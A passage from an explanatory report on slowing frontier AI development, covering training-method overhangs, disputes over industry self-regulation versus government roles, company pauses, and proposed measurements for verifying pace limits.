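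Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about what they call an overhang. If companies may not train a better model but keep discovering better training methods, the unused discoveries build up. A thief could steal them, or a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once and nearly catch up with the original trend. This would be like suddenly opening the dam of a full reservoir. Waiting periods also create an overhang, because finished models accumulate before anyone uses them. To reduce the problem, they would also limit research into better training methods. They still support OpenAI's proposal as it stands, because the delay gives people more time, and an overhang outweighs that benefit only if the later jump does more harm.

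The remaining dispute is over who should set the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower one. Mowshowitz objects that a company racing for the lead to set a good example also encourages others to race. Companies may also find it hard to agree, as The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* notes. Some forms of coordination would raise legal problems, and Amodei expects them to need government support.

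OpenAI said publicly that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to ifeng. That pause followed a series of accidents, whereas Anthropic said no accident had prompted its six-week delay. Investors don't seem to have expected the November commitments to hurt Anthropic much, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

Someone also has to check that any limit is being kept. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators could verify these figures, but the figures may be inconclusive. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers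 were very unsure what it meant.
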